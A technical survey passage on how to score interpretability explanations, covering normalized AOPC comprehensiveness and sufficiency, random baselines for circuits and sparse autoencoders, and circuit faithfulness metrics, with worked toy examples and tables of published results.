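Normalization considerably changed the comparison between models on these short reviews. Across the six review classifiers, DecompX had raw comprehensiveness scores from 0.22 to 0.61, so its explanations looked almost three times as faithful on one model as on another. The normalized scores ranged only from 0.61 to 0.84. The models' order also changed, as the one with the highest raw score rose from 0.61 to 0.69 while another rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

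For longer texts, Edin and colleagues estimated the limits with beam search and compared the raw and normalized rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
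| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.25, the lowest in the table, means that three in eight pairs of models swapped places. The rankings of methods changed much less, with correlations of at least 0.81. The one exception to this contrast is sufficiency on SNLI, where normalization left the ranking of models unchanged and slightly altered the ranking of methods, although Edin and colleagues describe the contrast as consistent across all datasets.

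Normalization matters more for short texts, and Edin and colleagues suggest this is because models ignore most words in a long text. A good ranking removes the few important words early and keeps the full drop in the model's output for the rest of the curve, while a bad ranking removes them at the end. Padding the toy models with 96 inputs that have no effect supports this. The ranges of $f_1$ and $f_2$, which were very different, become almost the same, at 0.02 to 0.99 and 0.014 to 0.996.

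### How wide the beam has to be

Edin and colleagues choose the beam size by starting at 1 and doubling it until both limits stay almost constant twice in a row. A beam of 5 was enough for every dataset except AG-News, which needed 1,000, or 200 times as many runs of the model. The researchers suspect that some groups of words affect the AG-News models only when removed together, which a narrow beam can miss, but they have not tested this explanation. Text length cannot be the reason, because the AG-News texts have a median of 37 words, while the longer Yelp reviews have a median of 52 and needed a beam of only 5.

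The short Yelp reviews also allow the error from beam search to be measured, because their exact limits are known. Across the 24 published combinations of model and method, normalized comprehensiveness was 0 to 0.04 higher with a beam of 5 than with the exact limits. An underestimated ceiling would cause an error in this direction. The error may be larger on long texts, for which there are no exact limits.

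Beam search with a beam size of 5 took about one minute for a 100-word input to BERT on an A100 graphics card and about ten minutes for an input of 512 tokens, the longest BERT accepts. At that rate, 1,000 inputs of the maximum length would take about a week. The limits depend only on the model and the input, so researchers can reuse them for every attribution method they want to score.

### Which published comparisons are in doubt

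Edin and colleagues identify eleven studies from leading venues that compare AOPC scores between models. Five introduce ways to train more interpretable models, for example by making them robust to small changes in the input. Others train models to produce explanations, propose architectures meant to explain themselves, or compare attribution methods in different settings, such as on unfamiliar data. A typical claim is that a new training method raises comprehensiveness, but this could happen because the new model relies on fewer words, without any explanation becoming more accurate.

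The normalization study casts doubt on these conclusions but does not refute them, because it tests other models and does not recompute the eleven results. One of the eleven is from Hase and colleagues, who found that training on partly hidden texts lowered the best comprehensiveness they could find, which is the estimated ceiling. An attribution could therefore get a lower raw score on the retrained model and still be closer to that model's ceiling. Their comparison of search methods on a single model is unaffected.

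Edin and colleagues recommend normalizing in every case except when ranking attribution methods on a single model. They recommend it even for two models that differ only in their training seed, since small differences in the learned values can shift the limits. The limits also depend on the input, so comparing one model's scores on two datasets raises the same problem.

Normalization does not always close the gap between models. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.63 for the BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.29 for the RoBERTa model trained on the same data. The normalized scores were 0.75 and 0.44, so the difference only shrank from 0.34 to 0.31. All the methods did worse on the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model's computation may not fit the assumptions behind attribution methods, many of which treat words as independent. This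 is plausible, but the choice of floor could also explain part of the gap.

### A random ranking does not score the same on every model

The floor in NAOPC is the score of the worst possible removal order. Few explanations come close to it, because a ranking that bad requires detailed knowledge of the model. A ranking made without information would be random, and random rankings get different normalized scores on different models. The following calculation is not in Edin and colleagues' paper.

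For the additive models, a random order removes on average a quarter of the weight after one step, half after two, and so on, so its expected AOPC is (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.625. This is halfway between the lower and upper limits for both $f_1$ and $f_2$, so the normalized score is 0.5.

For the other two models, we only need to know which pair each input belongs to. Let S stand for an input from the strong pair, worth 0.7, and W for one from the weak pair, worth 0.3. The 24 rankings fall into six patterns of S and W, with four rankings in each.

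| Ranking, most important first | OR: comprehensiveness | OR: sufficiency | AND: comprehensiveness | AND: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S S W W | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| S W S W | 0.425 | 0.325 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| S W W S | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| W S S W | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| W S W S | 0.325 | 0.425 | 0.825 | 0.925 |
| W W S S | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

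A random ranking has an expected normalized comprehensiveness of (0.417 − 0.325) / 0.275 = 0.33 on the OR model and (0.833 − 0.65) / 0.275 = 0.67 on the AND model. A method that scores 0.60 on the AND model is worse than guessing, even though one that scores 0.40 on the OR model is better. For sufficiency, where 0 is best, a random ranking gets 0.33 on the OR model and 0.67 on the AND model, so guessing scores better on the OR model.

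Min-max scaling thus gives all models the same end points, but random rankings can still score differently on each model. If the RoBERTa model in the previous comparison has many words that can stand in for each other, as in the OR model, random rankings would score low on it, and methods well above chance might too. Scoring random rankings on both models would show how much of the gap this explains.

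Zhou and Shah's published SST-2 scores give a rough idea of how much the choice of floor matters for a trained model. The ceiling is again their search optimum of 0.740. They did not search for the lowest possible comprehensiveness, but reversing the optimum's ranking turns its sufficiency of 0.020 into a comprehensiveness of 0.020, so the lowest possible average is at most 0.020.

| Method | Raw comprehensiveness | Normalized, random floor (0.218) | Normalized, worst-possible floor (0.020 or lower) |
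|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The order of the methods is the same in every column, but the plain gradient method's score depends heavily on the choice of floor. Its raw score is 44% of the ceiling, and with the worst-possible floor it gets a similar 0.43. With the random floor it gets 0.21, about a fifth of the distance from guessing to the best ranking found.

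The random score of 0.28 also shows that this classifier is far from additive. In an additive model, comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to the same total for every ranking, so random rankings score exactly halfway. On SST-2, the total is 0.43 for random rankings, 0.72 for LIME and 0.76 for the search optimum.

### One ranking may not reach both optima

Because their search optimum came first on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, Zhou and Shah suggest that one explanation could be optimal on both metrics at once. For an additive model this is true, because reversing the best removal order gives the worst one. It fails on the OR model, as the table of patterns shows. (This argument, too, is new here.)

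The best comprehensiveness on the OR model is 0.60, and only the pattern S S W W reaches it. That pattern has a sufficiency of 0.40, which is worse than the best possible 0.325 because lower is better. The two patterns that reach 0.325 have a comprehensiveness of 0.425 and 0.325. The second, S W W S, has the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness. It ranks one strong input at the top and the other at the bottom, although the two are interchangeable. Keeping only the top input preserves most of the output, which gives good sufficiency, but removing only that input changes nothing, which gives poor comprehensiveness. The AND model has the same conflict with the metrics reversed.

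This makes it hard to judge a sensible explanation by two separate ceilings. In both models, Shapley values assign 0.35 to each strong input and 0.15 to each weak one, which gives the ranking S S W W. The normalized comprehensiveness of this ranking is 1.00 on the OR model but 0.73 on the AND model. An evaluator who saw only the second score might look for a fault in the attribution, but the score is 0.27 short because reaching the ceiling on the AND model requires a different ranking.

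A joint reference optimum avoids the conflict. Zhou and Shah maximized the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The expected difference for a random ranking is zero on every model, because a reversed random ranking is still random. In their experiment it was 0.006. One can therefore normalize the difference by dividing it by the highest value that any single ranking achieves, which is 0.25 for $f_1$, 0.55 for $f_2$ and 0.20 for both the OR and AND models. On this scale, random rankings average 0 on all four models. The true weights score 1 on the additive models, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and Shapley values score 1 on the OR and AND models.

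On SST-2, this joint score is 0.90 for LIME, 0.80 for SHAP and 0.30 for the gradient method. Four toy models are not enough to show that the joint score works well in general, and a single score doesn't show which of the two properties an explanation lacks. Computing it also requires a search for the ceiling. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents containing both text and images, already reports a closely related quantity, the area between two perturbation curves, which it derives from the AOPC computation.

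### Inputs with almost no range

An input with a single word has only one removal order, so its two limits are equal and the normalized score is undefined. The same happens when removing words never changes the output. The published algorithm has no rule for these cases.

When the range is small but not zero, a small error in either limit can change the normalized score a lot. Suppose an input has limits of 0.40 and 0.42 and an attribution scores 0.41, which is 0.50 after normalization. If the beam search underestimates the upper limit by 0.005, the normalized score becomes 0.67. With limits of 0.20 and 0.70, the same error would change a normalized score of 0.50 by only 0.005.

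GPT-2 on SNLI may be a real example of a narrow attainable range, since its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced removed words with the end-of-text token. They suspect that a few of these tokens in the middle of a sentence disrupt the model no matter which words they replace. If so, the order of removal would make little difference to the scores.

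Normalization can change how methods rank on a single model when their scores are averaged over inputs, because inputs with a narrow range have much more influence than they do in the raw average. It cannot reorder the methods on any one input, since it subtracts the same floor from every score and divides by the same range.

| Method | Input with upper limit 0.8 | Input with upper limit 0.1 | Average raw score | Average normalized score |
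|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.295 | 0.76 |

P has the higher raw average, but Q scores much higher after normalization because of one input on which the order of removal hardly matters. This kind of reweighting could explain why the correlations for methods in the trained classifiers are below 1, even though Edin and colleagues conclude that normalization did not change the ranking of methods within a model.

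A more stable alternative is to average the scores and the limits over the dataset before dividing, as in the SST-2 calculation above. This gives 0.69 for P and 0.66 for Q. It always preserves the raw ranking of methods on one model, and a single input with a narrow range cannot distort it. However, inputs with a wide range dominate the result. Finding individual inputs with poor explanations, which Edin and colleagues also want to do, requires a separate score for each input, and each score needs to be reported with its range.

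### Cheaper substitutes and borrowed names

Some later papers cite NAOPC but compute something else. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) reports NAOPC for six language models and seven prompts. It describes the measure as the average drop in the model's score as the top-ranked tokens are replaced, and does not mention upper or lower limits. This is ordinary AOPC. The difference matters little for the paper's main comparison of attribution methods on the same model, but the name would mislead a reader who compared the values between models.

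Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, apply the idea to the learned features of sparse autoencoders and similar dictionaries. They remove the most important features and divide the fall in the model's output by the difference between its output with all the features and with none. This needs no search, but the difference is not an upper bound on the fall, so the normalized score can exceed 1. In one test, their comprehensiveness score, normalized this way after removing 32 features, reaches 1.946.

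A score above 1 is possible when some features count against the answer. Suppose a model has two features, one adding 0.8 to the output and the other subtracting 0.4. The output is 0.4 with both features and 0 with neither, a difference of 0.4. Removing only the helpful feature lowers the output from 0.4 to −0.4, a drop of 0.8. Dividing this drop by the difference of 0.4 gives a score of 2.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also normalizes between the output for the intact input and the output for the fully altered one. It then forces each curve to move in only one direction, which keeps the values between 0 and 1. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) divides each curve by the performance on the unaltered input. Both methods take little compute and correct for a model whose confidence starts low or can only fall slightly, but they don't correct for the way a model combines its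 inputs. All four toy models start at 1 and end at 0, so both methods would leave their ranges unchanged, from 0.325–0.60 for the OR model to 0.65–0.925 for the AND model.

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study whether explanations stay faithful after researchers remove attention layers from a language model. Removing layers produces a different model, which may have different limits on both scores. A change in either score is evidence about the explanations only if we know how much those limits changed.

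Other researchers use a random floor without estimating a ceiling. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* plots a curve for random removal alongside each method's curve. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), which explains models of brain recordings, reports AOPC relative to a random baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, scored by far the highest when computed separately for each recording. Heatmaps from a gradient-based method, averaged over many recordings, were only marginally better than random. Neither a raw AOPC nor a score normalized by the worst possible order would have shown this, since random rankings can score anywhere between the lower and upper limits.

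## Random baselines: the score of an explanation that carries no information

For attributions, the random floor is the average score of random rankings. Other explanations can be randomized in more than one way. A circuit has both a size and contents, and an SAE has hundreds of millions of learned values, some of which can stay random while the rest are trained. Researchers use four kinds of random baseline, each of which tests something different.

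| Baseline | What is random | What it shows if a method scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | The whole explanation | The method does better than guessing |
| Matched random explanation | Everything except a chosen property, such as size | The score does not come from that property alone |
| Partly random explanation | One part of the explanation, while training sets the rest | Learning that part raised the score |
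| Random network | The model, while the method stays the same | The score depends on what the model learned |

Matching a random baseline to the explanation on a property matters when that property raises the score by itself. For example, a circuit with more connections tends to behave more like the full model, whichever connections it includes.

### Published circuits against random circuits

The Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small has a published faithfulness score of 0.2. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, point out that this number is hard to interpret without a reference point, so they compare published circuits with random ones. Their measure is the average squared difference between the circuit's score on the task and the model's, so lower is better.

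A random circuit is built by adding random walks through the network, from input to output, until the circuit has the required number of connections. A published circuit passes if we can conclude, at the 5% significance level, that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. With a sample of 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96. This is stricter than beating the average random score, which a circuit could do while losing to many individual random circuits.

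The test is easiest when the random circuits are the same size as the published one, and it gets harder as they get larger. The Mary-and-John circuit and another GPT-2 circuit, which picks a later year to complete a date range, beat random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Two circuits from smaller networks, one that continues repeated sequences and one that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions, beat random circuits with 30% of the connections. A large random circuit may contain the whole published circuit and should then do about as well. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest that the required share of wins should not exceed the share of random circuits that don't contain the published one.

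They also tested whether removing a published circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the documentation circuit failed when random circuits of the same size came from the whole network.

For the two GPT-2 circuits, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, but only when the researchers replaced the removed values with values from an altered prompt rather than zeros. This may be because removing everything leaves the model's normal answer to the altered prompt, while removing only the circuit leaves a mixture of two computations that can push the answer in the wrong direction. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

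A circuit can beat random circuits and still fall well short of the full model. A circuit as good as the model at the task should outperform it on about half of the inputs. The Mary-and-John circuit outperformed the model on 24% of inputs, and the other three circuits did so on 3% to 10%.

A random baseline can also test whether a circuit needs a particular connection. Shi and colleagues add a random path to a circuit, remove one of the new connections and record how much the circuit's score changes. If removing an original connection changes the score no more than removing the random one did, the original connection is probably unnecessary. About half of the connections in the year circuit, and about a fifth in the Mary-and-John circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues also score random circuits in their MIB benchmark.

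### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the random-network baseline in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replace a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, either all at once, layer by layer until none of the original weights remain, or in a single layer. If the saliency map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the model learned. For a linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights always give a new explanation. Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's parameters, according to the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also compares the maps of a normal model with those of a model trained on shuffled labels.

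The result of the test depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained model and looked different for a random model. If an image contains only one object, a map that highlights it may look much the same whatever the model has learned. A method may therefore fail the test because of the images used, rather than because of a flaw in the method.

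Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to SAEs. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on four versions of each:

- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with new random weights, which have the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix;
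- the same, but with the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent the words at the input and output.

In a control experiment, the trained model received a new random vector each time a word occurred, so the input contained no consistent information about the text.

A language model then wrote a description of each sampled latent (an entry in the SAE's dictionary) and used the description to judge whether marked words activate the latent. The control scored near chance. The random networks scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, and on the largest model the results for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random networks with a single layer.

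In random networks, most latents were active on one word or a few. One was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its automatic description was about people or entities with authority over something. In the trained model, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of words, and some of these latents were still easy to describe. This difference is not visible in the average score, but it is visible in a latent's entropy, a simple measure of how widely its activity is spread over different words.

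A random network can have describable latents because it can preserve sparse structure in its input. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active features, $x=Dz+\text{noise}$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are the feature directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z+W\,\text{noise}$. This changes the directions, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, and in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, random networks with such functions even seemed to make their inputs sparser.

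Using a random network as a floor is complicated because the network still computes something, and an SAE that finds single-word latents in it may be describing that computation faithfully. A high score on a random network shows that the metric does not measure learning, but not that the explanation is wrong. Heap and colleagues make a similar distinction, and do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

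### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A partly random SAE keeps the trained network and makes the explanation random instead. An SAE has two halves. The encoder decides which latents are active for an activation $x$, and the decoder adds up their directions to reconstruct it:

$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $f$ sets most values of $z$ to zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines by restricting one of the halves:

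- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change. Only the encoder and the decoder's offset learn.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate each latent are random and never change. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which is an angle of at most about 37 degrees.

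The soft-frozen version came from an observation about normal training. After 5% of the training steps, most of one SAE's directions were still close to their random starting points, but it already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end.

The researchers trained SAEs on activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, two open language models. They used 500 million tokens of web text to train each SAE and gave it 32 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions, which is 73,728 latents for Gemma. They compared three main designs, ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which differ in how they keep most latents inactive. The baselines used the same data and settings as the normal SAEs.

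They used four metrics. Reconstruction is the share of variance explained. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent and then uses the description to predict which of 100 text passages activate it. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.50. Sparse probing selects the latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that latent alone predicts the concept. Guessing scores 0.50 here too. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact while leaving others intact. For example, the edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says people speak there. The score is the average of the success rates at altering the first fact and preserving the others.

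The table gives the main results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma. The last column, newly calculated for this report, is the trained SAE's score rescaled so that the best baseline becomes 0 and a score of 1 stays 1.

| Metric | Best baseline | Trained SAE | Share of the remaining room gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 | 23% |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 10% |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 | −4% |
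| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 | 29% |

On every metric, full training closes less than a third of the gap between the random baseline and a score of 1. But 1 is only an assumed ceiling. An SAE limited to about 160 active latents at a time might be unable to reconstruct an activation perfectly, and no single latent may be enough to identify a broad concept. If the best possible score for sparse probing were 0.80, the trained SAE would have closed 27% of the gap instead of 10%. One audit of SAE metrics avoids this assumption by scoring a perfect dictionary on synthetic activations.

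Korznikov and colleagues also take the best baseline for each metric, so their headline numbers come from different baselines. The results for each baseline are more mixed.

| SAE | Reconstruction | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
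| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything, and both fully frozen versions reconstruct activations much worse. Across all models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing, although each comparison used only three training runs. Picking the best baseline for each metric does not show that a largely random SAE is as good as a trained one, but it is a reasonable way to test whether a good score on that metric is proof of learning, because one counterexample is enough to show that it isn't.

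One failed run on Llama suggests where the floor for causal editing lies. A JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and scored 0.500 on probing, the same as guessing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE, because an edit that changes nothing leaves every other fact intact, which earns about half of the available score. The trained SAE is only 0.04 above the failed one on that layer, so we can infer little about either trained or frozen SAEs from similar editing scores there.

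### How random are the frozen baselines?

These baselines can still learn a lot from training. Freezing the decoder of a Gemma SAE leaves about 170 million encoder weights to train, and the soft-frozen version can adjust every weight. This matters most for interpretability and probing scores, which depend only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines when that happens, and it is fully trainable in both decoder baselines. If it learns to detect useful concepts, a high score is justified even if the decoder's directions are random.

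The frozen encoder is a better test for these two metrics because its activation patterns come from random weights. It does much worse on interpretability, where only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7. This supports the objection, since the headline 0.87 comes from a baseline with a trained encoder. On probing, the frozen encoder still reaches 0.638, which is 62% of the way from guessing to the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of latents some will match a concept by chance. Since the metric uses only the best latent, the realistic random floor for probing is well above 0.50.

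For the soft-frozen decoder, Korznikov and colleagues reply that, by their calculation, the chance of an arbitrary feature direction lying within the permitted angle of any of the 73,728 random starting directions is below 10<sup>−315</sup>. The baseline therefore almost certainly cannot represent a given feature exactly, but it can come fairly close. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature. Turning it the permitted 37 degrees towards the feature leaves an angle of about 53 degrees. That gives a cosine similarity of 0.6, compared with typically about 0.02 for an untrained direction. The soft-frozen decoder can thus learn a good deal about the model's features despite this bound.

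Under a tighter limit that requires a similarity of 0.95 to the starting direction, the same calculation gives a maximum similarity of 0.31 to a feature. Reconstruction then falls from 0.785 to 0.691, while probing falls only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. The two downstream metrics therefore depend only weakly on how far the directions can move.

A more general reply is that a baseline can carry some information, as long as it lacks the information that the score is supposed to confirm. Researchers label and edit individual latents on the assumption that their directions are features the model uses. If an SAE with mostly random directions edits facts just as well, the editing score is poor evidence for that assumption. This reply works for causal editing on layer 12 of Gemma, but it is weaker for interpretability, where the frozen encoder's results show that the score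 does depend on learning.

Another defence is that latents may be meaningful in groups rather than individually. Probing with five latents partly tests this, and the trained SAE leads more clearly there, scoring 0.849 against 0.797 for the best baseline. This lead closes 26% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, compared with about 10% for a single latent. Korznikov and colleagues consider the lead small, and add that a group's shared meaning would not justify labelling each latent in it. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not of SAEs in general, and recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and examining the gap on each metric separately.

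### High scores without the true features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so frozen baselines can't show whether a fully trained SAE finds them. Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones, which is more help than researchers have with a real model.

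When some features were much more common than others, as in real activations, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK requires the same number of active latents for every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

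On Gemma, the frozen versions of TopK were again competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the synthetic data. But if, as they argue, the metrics cannot detect whether an SAE has found the true features, similar scores on Gemma cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

### Similar scores from different features

SAEs can also get similar scores with different dictionaries when all their weights are trained normally. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. They paired each latent with one in the larger-data SAE, and counted the latent as shared if the encoder and the decoder both gave the same pairing with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The table shows results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.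 The scores are for an SAE with about 16,000 latents, 80 of them active at a time. "Loss recovered" measures how well the language model still predicts text when it uses the SAE's reconstruction.

| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Interpretability | Probing, one latent | Causal editing | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.732 | 0.555 | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.833 | 0.787 | 0.540 | 16.9% |
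| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.835 | 0.729 | 0.578 | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.821 | 0.765 | 0.573 | – |

The SAE trained on 1% of the data has almost none of the same latents by this standard, yet its scores are at most 0.033 lower. Between 5 and 50 million tokens, the share of matching latents grows thirteenfold, while the probing score rises and then falls. The metrics are still somewhat sensitive to the amount of training data. Across four BatchTopK configurations, SAEs trained on 500 million tokens scored significantly better than those trained on 5 million on loss recovered, interpretability and editing, but by only 0.007 to 0.032 on average.

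The choice of training data can improve one metric and worsen another. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations for diversity instead of at random, interpretability was higher in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse.

The share of matching latents needs its own reference points. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this is very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random values. A shared start could explain some of the agreement at 5 million tokens, where the encoder and decoder gave the same pairing for 66.6% of latents even though few were closely aligned. It would not explain why close matches become more common with more data.

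The highest achievable score may be below 100%. Earlier work by Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random initializations learn substantially different features. The overlap between two such SAEs, each trained on 500 million tokens, would be a more realistic maximum to compare with the 28.9%.

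## What counts as a perfect score for a circuit

Random circuits provide a floor for circuit scores. The full model is the obvious reference point at the high end, because a circuit should do what the model does, but it is not an upper bound. Some components lower the model's score on a task, so a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model.

### The faithfulness ratio

Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* as

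$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a competing answer. *m*(*C*) is the logit difference when the model runs on the original prompt but everything outside the circuit *C* takes the value it has on an altered prompt. In the empty circuit, ∅, every component has its altered value.

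The ratio resembles the normalized score defined earlier, with the empty circuit as the floor and the full model in place of the ceiling. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that its logit difference equals the full model's.

The scores in between depend on the altered prompt. Suppose the model favours "Mary" by 4 on the original prompt and "John" by 4 on the altered one. A circuit that favours neither name then scores (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5. If the model instead favours neither name on the altered prompt, *m*(∅) is 0 and the same circuit scores 0.

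A toy model shows how the ratio can exceed 1. Its four components, P, Q, R and N, add 4, 2, 1 and −3 to the logit difference, so the full model's logit difference is 4. An ablated component adds nothing. N stands for components such as GPT-2's "negative name mover" heads, which lower the score of the correct name. The table shows the circuit's faithfulness as components are added in three orders.

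| Order of joining | One component | Two | Three | All four | Average of first three | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect first, ignoring sign: P, N, Q, R | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Most helpful first: P, Q, R, N | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 0.42 |
| Closest to the model: P, Q, N, R | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.25 |

The second order has the highest average faithfulness, but its three-component circuit favours the right answer 1.75 times as strongly as the model does. The third order's faithfulness stays closest to 1. None of the 24 possible orders has an average distance from 1 below 0.25, so no order can match the model perfectly at every circuit size, even though the model is tiny.

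### One score for all circuit sizes

Researchers have used the ratio for two purposes: to find components that help with a task, and to find all the components that affect it, including ones that hurt performance. Mueller and colleagues consider both legitimate and define a metric for each. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

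$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit $C_k$ contains at most a share $k$ of the network's edges, the connections between its components. MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges) and joins the points with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule). It adds the edges with the highest scores first for CPR, as in the second row of the toy table, and those with the highest absolute scores first for CMD, as in the first row.

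*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) objects that CMD penalizes a method for correctly detecting harmful components. The toy model supports this objection, since adding N second lowers faithfulness to 0.25. But CPR has the opposite fault, because it is highest when N is added last, even though a circuit without N misrepresents the model.

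Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, try a compromise similar to the one in the third row. They fill a fixed share of the circuit with the most helpful edges and choose the rest by the size of their effect. The best share varies between models and tasks, so they tune it on separate validation data.

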